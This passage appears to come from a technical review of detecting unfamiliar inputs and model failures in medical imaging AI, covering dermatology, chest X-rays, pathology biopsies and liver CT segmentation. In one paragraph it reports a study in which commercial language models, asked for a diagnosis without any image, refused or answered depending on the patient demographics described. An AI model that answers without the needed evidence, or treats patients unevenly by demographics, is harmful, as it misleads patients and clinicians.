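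Even the best version would raise many false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 patients had an unseen condition, a threshold that caught 190 of them would also flag about 490 of the other 800. Only 28% of the flags would be correct, and roughly two patients in three would be flagged and get no automated diagnosis. Results were better for the most dangerous unseen conditions (AUROC 0.89), but that group had only 64 test cases.

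### What each kind of error costs

Roy and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake. Misdiagnosing a common condition carries a penalty of 1, as does labelling an unseen condition as a common one. Withholding a diagnosis from a patient with a common condition carries a penalty of 0.5, because that patient can still seek advice elsewhere. Correct diagnoses and correct refusals carry no penalty. A dermatologist checked these values.

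Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1, and withholding a diagnosis carries a penalty of 0.5 if the patient has a common condition and none if the condition is unseen. Let q be the chance that the condition is unseen, and suppose the model correctly diagnoses 76% of patients with common conditions. The average penalty is then q + 0.24(1 − q) for giving a diagnosis and 0.5(1 − q) for withholding it. These are equal when q is about 0.21, so the model should withhold a diagnosis when q is higher. In the test, the total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the unseen conditions.

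The best threshold in a clinic would probably be less strict. Unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of the whole collection, and a larger share of flags are false alarms when unseen conditions are rarer. Roy and colleagues also graded each test condition by how much harm it could do if untreated, but the calculation applies the same penalty for missing a life-threatening disease as for missing a harmless one.

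### Held-out findings on chest X-rays

In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) tested whether detectors that work on everyday images also work on unseen chest findings. They first trained a classifier on photographs of animals and vehicles and used pictures of house numbers as the OOD images. They then turned to CheXpert, the public collection of chest X-rays. One classifier learned to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and the OOD films showed fractures. Another learned to tell lung opacity (a pale area in the lung) from fluid around the lung, and the OOD films showed fractures or pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC for each test:

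| Method | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| ODIN | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of these methods on house numbers but close to chance on the X-rays. It was also the weakest method in Roy and colleagues' comparison. By contrast, feature methods did best on medical images in Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark, but many of the OOD images there also came from different equipment. When Berger and colleagues plotted the features of the chest films, the fractures overlapped heavily with the familiar findings, so distance could do little to separate them.

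ODIN did far better, and the whole gain came from its small change to the pixels, which made the familiar findings easier to separate. The change also pushed nearly every prediction to very high confidence. This didn't lower the AUROC, but a hospital would have struggled to set a threshold because the scores were almost identical. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 spread the scores out again.

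It would be risky to conclude that ODIN solves the problem, because Cao and colleagues had included it in their benchmark and found that no method reliably detected held-out chest findings. They used different X-ray collections and classifiers with ten findings instead of two, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The pneumonia test is also a little odd medically, since pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity and "lung opacity" would often have been a reasonable answer.

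### Rare diagnoses in stomach and colon biopsies

The best results for unseen diseases come from pathology. *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) studied biopsies from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Ten common findings account for about 90% of the hospital's stomach and colon biopsies, and the remaining 10% included 56 different diseases. The paper's anomaly detection method counts common diseases such as gastritis as normal, along with healthy tissue.

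The researchers used 1,973 slides of common findings for training and testing in turn, and 200 slides of rarer ones only for testing. They also collected 2,901 slides from other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver, as example outliers. One network learned to tell common stomach findings from this other tissue, and another did the same for the colon. Half of the outlier tiles came from the digestive tract and half from elsewhere. They removed outlier tiles that looked too much like the familiar ones, since muscle and connective tissue occur in most organs.

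A slide's score is the average of its highest-scoring 10% of tiles, which gives a small tumour more weight. The AUROC was 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon. Without retraining, the AUROCs were 0.945 and 0.86, respectively, on slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner. The Munich test was somewhat easier than routine use would be, because the researchers left out slides with tears unlike those seen in Berlin and matched the severity of inflammation in the colon samples.

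Cancers got the highest scores. The detectors missed some subtle conditions, including a harmless brown discolouration of the colon and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the tissue surface. Even pathologists often need a special stain to see this infection.

Dippel and colleagues also calculated how many common cases a hospital could clear automatically. With a threshold low enough to catch every rare case, the detector would clear 36% of common stomach cases but only 4% of common colon cases. Leaving out the two conditions above raises the colon figure to 22%. In *AI in medicine*, a statement from the university LMU Munich, Frederick Klauschen, one of the researchers, estimates that AI could automatically diagnose a quarter to a third of cases. For the colon, that estimate appears to depend on leaving out those two conditions.

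The paper overstates its result when it says that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could be processed "without the risk of missing" a rarer disease. The researchers set the threshold using the same 100 rare slides per organ that they tested it on. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, catching all 100 would be consistent with missing up to about 3% in the long run. Also, 74 of the rare slides came from archives going back to 2000. If age or staining made the older slides look different, some could have been easier to detect.

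### Do foundation models change the picture?

Foundation models are trained on far more tissue, skin or text data than single-task classifiers, so their features might capture differences that aren't needed to tell eight diagnoses apart. The evidence is most encouraging in pathology. Dippel and colleagues combined a nearest-neighbour score with CTransPath, a model pretrained on 32,220 slides. It reached 0.95 for the stomach and 0.90 for the colon, almost the same as their own networks, without needing thousands of slides from other organs. ZIO, the detector by Kahya and colleagues, also uses foundation models. It did well on rare brain tumours and somewhat less well on rare lung cancers.

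Progress is less clear for skin conditions. Di Salvo and colleagues' 2026 detector, which used features from a general-purpose vision model, did little better than chance on left-out types of skin lesion. In the 2025 comparison by Abdi and colleagues, detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.77 on left-out skin conditions, using images shrunk to 128 pixels a side. Neither study exceeded the 0.83 that Roy and colleagues reported in 2021, although the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

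For chest X-rays, Abdi and colleagues' main detector scored 0.87 on pneumonia and 0.89 on a COVID-19 collection, but the familiar X-rays in those tests were all healthy, so the detector only had to distinguish sick from healthy. The COVID-19 collection is also an exception to the rule that unseen diseases are harder to detect than other types of medical image, since the same detector scored only 0.71 on the latter there.

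In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to detect unknown diseases that resemble known ones. They use a model trained on images paired with text, combine the features it extracts at several scales, and generate artificial outliers designed to be hard to tell from familiar images. They report better detection than existing methods on three public medical datasets.

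Some newer skin models have good "OOD" results that don't involve unseen diseases. For example, *Skin-R1* (2025) reports an average diagnostic accuracy of 72% on "OOD" data, meaning images from other collections, and 64% on familiar data. These figures measure how often the model names the disease correctly, not whether it detects that a disease is new to it.

### An "other" class, a separate detector or a longer list

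Researchers disagree about how to fix the closed list. The most direct approach is to add an "other" class. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Skin Lesion Classification and Diagnosis* describes a team that tried this on the ISIC images, using unknown images from various sources. The 2019 winner's result counts against this approach, because it also collected extra examples and recognised only 1.6% of the hidden images. However, those examples may have been poorly matched to the hidden images. Roy and colleagues took theirs from the same clinics as the common cases, and even a single "other" class then raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76. But developers need such examples, and most of the benefit came after the first 17 rare conditions.

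A separate detector needs no images of rare diseases, and a hospital can add one to a finished product, but it may react to differences that don't affect the diagnosis. Berger and colleagues point out that a score based on the diagnostic model's own confidence avoids this in theory, since it should change only when the model is affected. That argument is weaker for unseen diseases, because the model can be confidently wrong about them, and the score will then be wrong too. Dippel and colleagues' results show that a separate detector can work well when the familiar findings are few and the laboratory's slides are consistent.

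The third option is to add many more diseases to the list. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) includes a test with 498 skin conditions, and *SkinFlow* (2026) tests diagnosis across about 200 conditions without giving the model a fixed list. A doctor would rather have the name of a rare disease than a warning that something is unfamiliar, and each disease added to the list leaves one fewer for a detector to catch. Training examples are scarce, though. The 498 conditions in *SkinGPT-X* share 14,856 training images, about 30 each on average, and the rarest will have fewer. No list can include a disease that doctors have not yet described, such as COVID-19 before the end of 2019. A model that answers in free text can name diseases outside any list, but it can also give a wrong name confidently, so someone still has to test whether it declines to answer when it should.

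These options can be combined. Roy and colleagues' network has outputs for 68 rare diseases but reports only their sum. That made sense in their test, where none of the 68 appeared. Some of them would appear in a clinic, and the software could suggest a name when one rare disease was much more probable than the others and give a plain warning when the probability was spread over many.

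## Do detectors notice when the patients are different?

A population shift, unlike an unseen disease, may leave no trace in any single image. If a clinic that mostly served young adults starts serving a retirement village, each older patient's scan may still resemble scans in the training set, and only the mix of patients has changed.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* tested the ODIN detector on handwritten digits, using two classifiers and giving each only 5s. The first classifier had been trained on every digit except 5. ODIN had an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 80% of the 5s at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar digits. The second classifier had been trained on all ten digits. With it, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.44 and caught 4% of the 5s, about what random flagging would achieve. Each 5 was familiar to the second classifier, so detecting the unusual run of 5s would take a batch of images. *Distribution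 shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) uses batches to look for over-represented ethnic groups.

### When disease becomes less common

Suppose a chest X-ray model flags 68.6% of abnormal films and correctly clears 83.9% of normal ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, measured these rates at a hospital in Vietnam. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the model's training set but only 27.9% of the films at the hospital. The table applies the same two rates to 1,000 films with each mix:

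| | 48.4% abnormal | 27.9% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films flagged | 332 | 191 |
| Abnormal films missed | 152 | 88 |
| Normal films flagged | 83 | 116 |
| Normal films cleared | 433 | 605 |
| Flags that are correct | 80% | 62% |
| Cleared films that are normal | 74% | 87% |

The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, falls from 80% to 62%, although the model treats each film as before. A doctor used to four correct flags in five would now get about three in five. Clear results, however, are more likely to be correct than before. No film in the right-hand column is unfamiliar, so an OOD detector has nothing to detect.

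### A chest X-ray system in Vietnam

The real deployment was messier than this example. In November and December 2020, Nguyen and colleagues ran a system called VinDr-CXR on chest films at Phu Tho General Hospital, which had supplied none of its training images. They compared its output with the radiologists' reports for 6,285 examinations and summarised the results with the F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2)

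TP is the number of abnormal films flagged, FP the number of normal films flagged and FN the number of abnormal films missed. F1 fell from 0.831 on 9,611 validation films to 0.653 at the hospital.

The two columns of the table above have F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.65. If the validation films had the same mix as the training films, the lower share of abnormal films therefore explains about half of the fall. The other half must come from lower sensitivity, lower specificity or both, and there are several possible reasons for that:

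- Many of the missed films showed broken ribs or collarbones, and only 0.46% of the training examples had those labels.
- The training films came from two kinds of X-ray equipment, computed and digital radiography, while the hospital used only digital.
- The hospital's radiologists knew things about their patients that the model did not.
- The reference answers changed too. Radiologists had labelled the training images directly, but at the hospital a program counted a report as abnormal unless it contained set phrases for a normal chest wall, pleura (the lining of the lungs), lungs and mediastinum (the middle of the chest). A normal film with an unusually worded report would have counted as a miss.

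Nguyen and colleagues could not say how much each cause contributed, because everything changed at once and they had no breakdown of diseases at the hospital. They also published only an F1 score for the validation films, without sensitivity and specificity, so readers cannot tell which of the two dropped. Radiologists could have narrowed down the causes by labelling a sample of the hospital's films the same way as the training images, then comparing results with and without fractures.

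VinDr-CXR already screened its inputs with a separate classifier, trained on frontal chest films, side views and other body parts, which rejected anything that did not look like a frontal chest film. The classifier had an F1 of 0.980 in validation. But it would accept a frontal film of a patient with a broken rib, because it only checks the type of image.

### Children and adult tools

Guidance that the Royal College of Radiologists published in 2026, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, includes a case study of a tool used outside its intended population. The document calls the case both a "hypothetical illustration" and an "anonymised clinical example", so the case is better read as a plausible failure than a confirmed incident.

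In the case study, a busy emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, which includes both adults and children. The tool is not approved for children, and it does not prioritise the scan of a child with bleeding inside the skull. The radiographer who takes the scan notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming that the tool will move it up. The radiologist finds the scan several hours later. The harm described is a delay, although the appendix's title refers to misdiagnosis.

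An OOD detector might have flagged this scan, and a simple age check would have flagged it if the patient's recorded age was correct. Neither would have helped unless the flag also moved the scan up the queue. A rule that only stopped the tool from analyzing children's scans would have left this child waiting just as long.

The department in the case study solved the problem with an age check that automatically moved every child's CT head scan to the top of the list, whether or not it looked abnormal. A hospital needs to know which ages a tool covers to set up such a check, but the Royal College cites a finding that suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

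An age limit of 18 can also exclude many patients on whom a model works well. In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) trained models on adults' heart ultrasound images to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, then tested them on 5,796 images of children. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The average score was above 0.90 in every age group from one year up, but only 0.84 to 0.85 for babies under one, who accounted for 304 of the images. An adults-only rule would also have withheld the other 5,492 images, on which the models mostly did well. Shin and colleagues' chest X-ray results showed a similar pattern.

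Fischer and Özkan Elsen also examined whether the models were most uncertain where the outlines were wrong, by correlating a map of uncertainty with a map of errors for each image. For babies, the correlation was 0.39 with an ensemble of ten networks and 0.11 with PHiSeg, a model designed to capture disagreement between human annotators. Their own method, VIDS-Seg, scored 0.52. It keeps most of the network fixed and draws many versions of the final layer, and training encourages those versions to differ more when the new image is unlike the training images. Temperature scaling raised the three figures to 0.54, 0.33 and 0.62.

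These correlations indicate where in a baby's image to look for errors, but not whether the system would flag babies more often than teenagers. A correlation doesn't measure the overall level of uncertainty, and VIDS-Seg's correlation was almost the same for older children, at 0.50. Fischer and Özkan Elsen acknowledge that the method may not yet be enough as a standalone alert.

### Skin tone and accuracy

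Age is usually in the image file, but skin tone often is not. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an early version of a study published in 2022, collected 440 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. They graded skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and matched patients with dark and light skin by diagnosis, age and sex as closely as they could. They then ran three algorithms that classify lesions as benign or malignant:

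| Algorithm | AUROC, types I–II | AUROC, types V–VI | Cancers caught, types I–II | Cancers caught, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | Very few | Very few |

All three models had scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test images. The new set was harder overall, because doctors rarely biopsy lesions that are obviously harmless. It also contained uncommon diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUROC was about the same for light and dark skin (0.68 and 0.70), but the gap remained for the other two models. ModelDerm's training images came from white and Asian patients, and the others' came mostly from white patients. Three training methods designed to make a model work equally well across groups did not close DeepDerm's gap.

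The light-skin group had only 49 cancers and the dark-skin group had 48, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the general pattern held up in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies and found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. The Fitzpatrick scale is a weak point in this research, since *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that it was never meant as a general measure of skin tone.

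### Do unfamiliarity scores rise for darker skin?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) tested OOD detection on a classifier trained mostly on images of light skin. They used three sets of OOD images. Two each showed a skin condition left out of training, and the third contained ordinary photographs taken with phones and digital cameras. Software estimated skin tone from the brightness and yellowness of the healthy skin in each image, so dim lighting could make light skin count as dark.

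Kim and colleagues compared six versions of their detectors on each of the three sets. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, the AUROC was higher for dark skin than for light skin. They suggest that the shortage of dark skin in the training images may be partly responsible. But ten of those 13 results came from the two sets of left-out conditions, which contained only 10 and 9 images of dark skin. On the photographs, which included 326 images of dark skin, three detectors had a higher AUROC for dark skin and three for light skin. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.92 for dark skin and 0.89 for light skin, while the maximum softmax probability had 0.73 for dark skin and 0.76 for light skin.

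All of these images were OOD for another reason, so a higher score was correct. The experiment did not measure how often the detector raises a false alarm for patients with dark skin and a familiar disease. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021) warns that developers need to test such detectors on a wider range of skin colours before anyone uses them.

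### Flag rates by patient group

A detector's overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between patient groups. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 familiar images, one per patient, for a rate of 5%. If 900 of the patients belong to a majority group and the detector flags 4% of them, that group accounts for 36 flags. The other 14 fall on the remaining 100 patients, a rate of 14%. *When Does Score Fusion Help?*, a paper on detectors for cameras and laser sensors, recommends checking the false-alarm rate separately for each group for this reason.

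*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that a classifier could predict patients' recorded sex, age and race from a chest X-ray model's features, with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. A detector that measures distances between such features could therefore flag one racial group more often. Radiologists cannot identify race from a chest X-ray, so they would see no reason for the extra flags in the image.

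Few studies report how often OOD detectors flag images from each patient group, and most recent studies measure something related. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray disease classifiers at each of two hospitals. None had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But with one threshold for everyone, the false positive rate differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 percentage points, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. The models ranked each group's images about equally well, but some groups' scores were higher overall. An OOD detector with a single threshold could have the same problem.

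Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, studied a model that grades breast density. The model's average uncertainty was nearly the same for every racial group, at 0.287 for white patients and 0.292 for Black patients on one measure, so an uncertainty threshold might flag the groups at similar rates. Even so, as the share of uncertain cases excluded rose from 1% to 25%, the average gap between racial groups widened from 0.041 to 0.059, while overall agreement with radiologists improved from 0.646 to 0.682 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of this may be due to chance, since Asian patients made up 1.8% of the data and, as Lotfinia and colleagues note, small samples produce gaps even between groups that a model treats equally well.

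Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) examined oral cancer and skin images by patient group. The prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis about equally often in most groups, but their average size varied between groups, so some groups would get more undecided results even where the error guarantee held.

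Models that also read text can base a refusal on the patient's description alone. *Hearsay* (2026) asked three commercial models for diagnoses without attaching an image, so the only right response was to refuse. The requests used 13 descriptions that varied the patient's stated demographics. For Claude, the association between the description and whether it refused, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.92 for requests about skin images and 0.58 for those about X-rays. For GPT-5.4, it was between 0.21 and 0.40.

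### Protecting patients or excluding them

Withholding a wrong result can protect a patient. DeepDerm missed about 37 of the 48 cancers on dark skin, and a false all-clear could delay a biopsy. But a flagged patient also loses whatever the tool offers, such as a faster answer, and the patients flagged most often may be those who already have the most trouble seeing a specialist.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses the same dilemma in criminal sentencing, where software might leave uncertain cases to the judge alone. Whether that helps the defendant depends on how well the judge decides without it. Suppose a medical model misses 30% of cancers in some group. Withholding its output helps if the patient then sees a dermatologist who misses 15%, but harms the patient if the only alternative is a clinician who misses 50%. The penalty that Roy and colleagues set for withholding a diagnosis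 should therefore be higher where patients have nowhere else to seek advice.

Withholding uncertain results doesn't guarantee fairness among the remaining patients either. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested this approach on income predictions. Accuracy improved, but the rate of missed positives still differed by up to 40 percentage points between white men and Black women.

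The right response depends on why the model does worse for a group. In Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, the models ranked images about equally well in every racial group, so a hospital could reduce the excess false alarms by adjusting the disease threshold. If a detector withheld those patients' results, they would lose a tool that works. DeepDerm's AUROC on dark skin was 0.50, so no threshold could have made it useful there, and withholding its output was safer until someone improved the model. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, further training on suitable images narrowed the gap in Daneshjou and colleagues' study.

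## Does a high unfamiliarity score mean the model is wrong?

Withholding a result protects a patient only if the result would have been wrong. An OOD detector doesn't measure that directly, because a model can be right or wrong about familiar and unfamiliar images alike:

| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | An adult's chest X-ray from the training hospital, correctly scored as normal | A CT scan from the same collection as the training scans, on which the model outlines a mass outside the kidney as if it were kidney |
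| Unfamiliar image | A liver CT scan from a hospital abroad, with an outline that needs no editing | A baby's chest X-ray, on which a program for adults marks the healthy thymus as a nodule |

An OOD detector is meant to identify scans unlike the training data, while a failure detector is meant to identify scans on which the model fails. Suppose 500 scans come from the training hospital, where the model fails on 5%, and 500 come from a new hospital, where it fails on 10%. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 500 scans from the new hospital. It would catch 50 of the 75 failures, but it would also flag 450 of the 925 good results. Its AUROC would be 1 for telling the hospitals apart and 0.59 for finding failures.

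### A liver model in use at a cancer centre

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six scores on a model that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already deployed. The model outlines the liver on CT scans, which helps doctors measure the liver's volume and plan surgery. It is an nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network that automatically configures many of its settings from the data. Its developers trained it on 2,840 scans.

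The researchers took one routine scan from each of 400 patients at MD Anderson and one from each of 100 patients scanned elsewhere. The outside scans came from 69 sites in seven countries and from 31 scanner models. The researchers used scans from another 400 patients, taken at three sites on nine scanner models, only to set the thresholds.

Routine scans have no reference outline, so two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher rated the model's outlines from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or less meant that at least 10% of the liver slices needed editing, and the majority decided whether an outline had failed. The outlines failed on 13 of the 400 internal scans and 5 of the 100 external ones.

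The average rating was 4.47 for internal scans and 4.49 for external scans, so the change of hospital and scanner made almost no difference to typical outline quality. A detector that flagged every scan from a new site would have flagged 95 good outlines to catch 5 bad ones. Most failures came from the patient's anatomy. The model often drew enlarged left lobes too small, and it also failed on some livers with many cysts or tumours and on some scans with a distended stomach.

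### Pairwise DSC and Pairwise Surface DSC

This nnU-Net consists of five copies, each trained on a different four-fifths of the training scans, and it averages their outputs to make the final outline. Comparing the five separate outlines therefore takes little extra computation. Pairwise DSC does this with the Dice score (DSC), calculated from volumes instead of areas. With five copies there are ten pairs, and the score is:

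s(x) = 1 − average of DSC(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of outlines

Suppose four copies outline the same 1,500 ml liver and the fifth leaves out 100 ml of it. The fifth copy's Dice score with each of the others is 2 × 1,400 / (1,500 + 1,400) = 0.966, and the other six pairs score 1. The average is 0.986, so s(x) is 0.014. This is about twice the study's threshold of 0.0068, which is so low because the copies normally agree almost perfectly.

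Volume overlap is a crude guide to whether an outline is usable. Two spheres with the same centre and radii of 70 mm and 73 mm have a Dice score of 0.94, although their boundaries are 3 mm apart everywhere. Surface DSC measures the share of points on the two surfaces that lie within a set tolerance of the other surface. Bennett and colleagues set the tolerance at 2 mm, which would give these spheres a score of 0. If the radii were 70 mm and 71 mm, surface DSC would be 1, but the Dice score would be 0.98, low enough to trigger a false alarm at the study's threshold. Pairwise Surface DSC, which the researchers introduced in this paper, averages surface DSC over the ten pairs and subtracts the result from 1.

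The table gives their results. "Passed" is the share of good outlines that each method left unflagged, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Internal AUROC | Internal failures caught | Passed, internal | External AUROC | External failures caught | Passed, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.64 (0.45–0.80) | 7 of 13 | 80% | 0.60 | 2 of 5 | 52% |
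| Temperature scaling | 0.56 (0.36–0.76) | 2 of 13 | 96% | 0.47 | 1 of 5 | 83% |
| Energy score | 0.55 (0.35–0.75) | 4 of 13 | 85% | 0.37 | 0 of 5 | 60% |
| Ensemble disagreement, voxel by voxel | 0.78 (0.59–0.93) | 10 of 13 | 63% | 0.97 | 5 of 5 | 54% |
| Pairwise DSC | 0.91 (0.83–0.97) | 11 of 13 | 77% | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 76% |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 13 of 13 | 88% | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 77% |

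Comparing several copies clearly worked better than using the confidence of the combined output. The evidence that Pairwise Surface DSC works better than Pairwise DSC is weaker. Pairwise Surface DSC caught two more of the 18 failures, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.50). Its gain in AUROC was statistically significant, but Bennett and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting such a gain.

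The perfect sensitivities are also less certain than they look. The paper reports their confidence intervals as 1.00 to 1.00, but these come from repeatedly resampling the same scans, and a method that caught every failure in the original data also catches every failure in each resample. An exact 95% interval has a lower bound of 0.75 when a method catches 13 of 13 failures and 0.48 when it catches 5 of 5.

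The scans used to set the thresholds contained 52 failures, more than the two test sets combined. On those scans, Pairwise Surface DSC had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 even at the best threshold, compared with 0.94 on the internal test. The difference may come from how the readers defined failure. One radiologist alone judged the 52 and was stricter than the majority, failing 10% of the internal test outlines where the majority failed 3%. Pairwise Surface DSC may therefore be excellent at finding obvious failures but only fairly good at finding those experts disagree on.

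### Distances in a liver model's features

Bennett and colleagues call their six methods OOD detectors, but all six use the model's outputs and none measures distance from the training scans. Woodland, Patel and colleagues had tested such distances on three liver MRI models and on what appears to be the same CT model (*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2024). They labelled a scan OOD if the model did badly on it, which they defined as a Dice score below 0.95 between the model's outline and a reference outline, or below 0.80 for one model that almost never reached 0.95.

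A segmentation network produces far more features than a classifier, which makes the Mahalanobis distance hard to compute. For the smallest MRI test, inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours and storing the result took 75.5 GB. The average distance was about 1,200 for the training scans and 1.5 billion for the test scans. It was nearly the same for test scans with good outlines (1.47 billion) as for those with bad ones (1.52 billion), so it carried no useful information about failure. With only 337 training scans and so many features, the fitted distribution has almost no width in most directions, and practically any new scan is extremely far from it.

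Woodland and colleagues then shrank the list of features before measuring distances. One way was principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the training features vary most. This cut the computation to about three seconds and raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.93. The table gives the AUROC for finding bad outlines, using the best way of shrinking the features in each case:

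| Liver model | Bad outlines | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, fewer features | Nearest neighbours, fewer features | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, small test | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, Swin UNETR network | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI, nnU-Net | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT, nnU-Net | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

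These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings with the highest AUROC on the test scans. The figures for the MRI nnU-Net also depend on just three good outlines. On CT, the only kind of scan that Bennett and colleagues studied, distances remained poor at finding bad outlines even with the best settings.

In the small MRI test, the six scans with the highest distances all came from one patient, who had a large liver tumour and was missing parts of the liver. The distances correctly marked this patient as unfamiliar, but the quality of the six outlines varied widely, and the distances did not show which ones needed correcting.

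### The same methods on both tasks

Zenk and colleagues tested failure detection on six sets of scans, covering brain tumours, the heart, the prostate, kidney tumours and COVID-19 lung damage. Most of the test sets included scans that differed from the training data, such as scans from other manufacturers' scanners. The kidney test set had no such change, but the models still failed on some of its scans. In the other sets, the models outlined some of the changed scans well.

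To compare methods, the researchers defined the error of an outline as one minus its Dice score. They then accepted outlines from most to least confident and, at each step, computed the average error of those accepted so far. The average over all steps is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

If four outlines have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72 and the confidence scores rank them perfectly, the running averages are 0.1, 0.3, 0.433 and 0.505, and the AURC is 0.335. Swapping the two worst outlines in the ranking raises the AURC only to 0.336. Swapping the two best raises it to 0.435, because the most trusted outline now has an error of 0.5. A rank correlation would fall by the same amount for either swap, although swapping the two best is far more dangerous.

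Pairwise DSC between five networks was the best method overall. For kidney tumours and COVID-19, its AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a common baseline, which averages one network's uncertainty over all pixels. That average is known to be flawed because uncertainty is usually high along an organ's edge, so a large organ raises the score even if the outline is good. The same flaw may help explain the weak softmax results on livers at MD Anderson.

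The Mahalanobis distance was not among the best methods for finding failures, but it came first on most of the datasets when Zenk and colleagues used it to tell changed scans from familiar ones. The method worked as designed, by detecting unfamiliar scans (the rows of the table at the start of this section), but a clinician usually needs to know whether the model is wrong (the columns).

Pairwise DSC can also miss errors that all the networks share. Some prostate scans showed a coil placed in the rectum to improve the image, and none of the training scans had one. The five networks drew very different outlines on these scans, so the failures were easy to detect. On one kidney scan, however, all five outlined the same tissue outside the kidneys, so the score did not flag the error.

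### Earlier results on classifiers

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues had already reached similar conclusions about classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). They pointed out that papers on OOD detection usually present it as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but the tests label each image as an outlier or not, regardless of whether the classifier got it right. A detector therefore gets credit for accepting a familiar image that the classifier misdiagnoses.

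One study compared many confidence scores on familiar images and on several kinds of changed image. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. Methods designed for OOD detection did best only on new classes that were very different from the training classes, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. On a pathology dataset with a test set from outside the training hospitals, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 6.3% with the maximum softmax probability and 9.5% with the Mahalanobis distance.

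Jaeger and colleagues also found that when a network is very confident, a computer can round many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked by confidence. For one network trained on everyday images, storing numbers with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Softmax may therefore have lost some comparisons with other methods because of rounding.

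*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The test images mostly came from the same sources as the training images, so nearly all the errors were on familiar images. Every score did clearly better than chance, but none, including those with a good record in OOD detection, consistently beat softmax. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the scores still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

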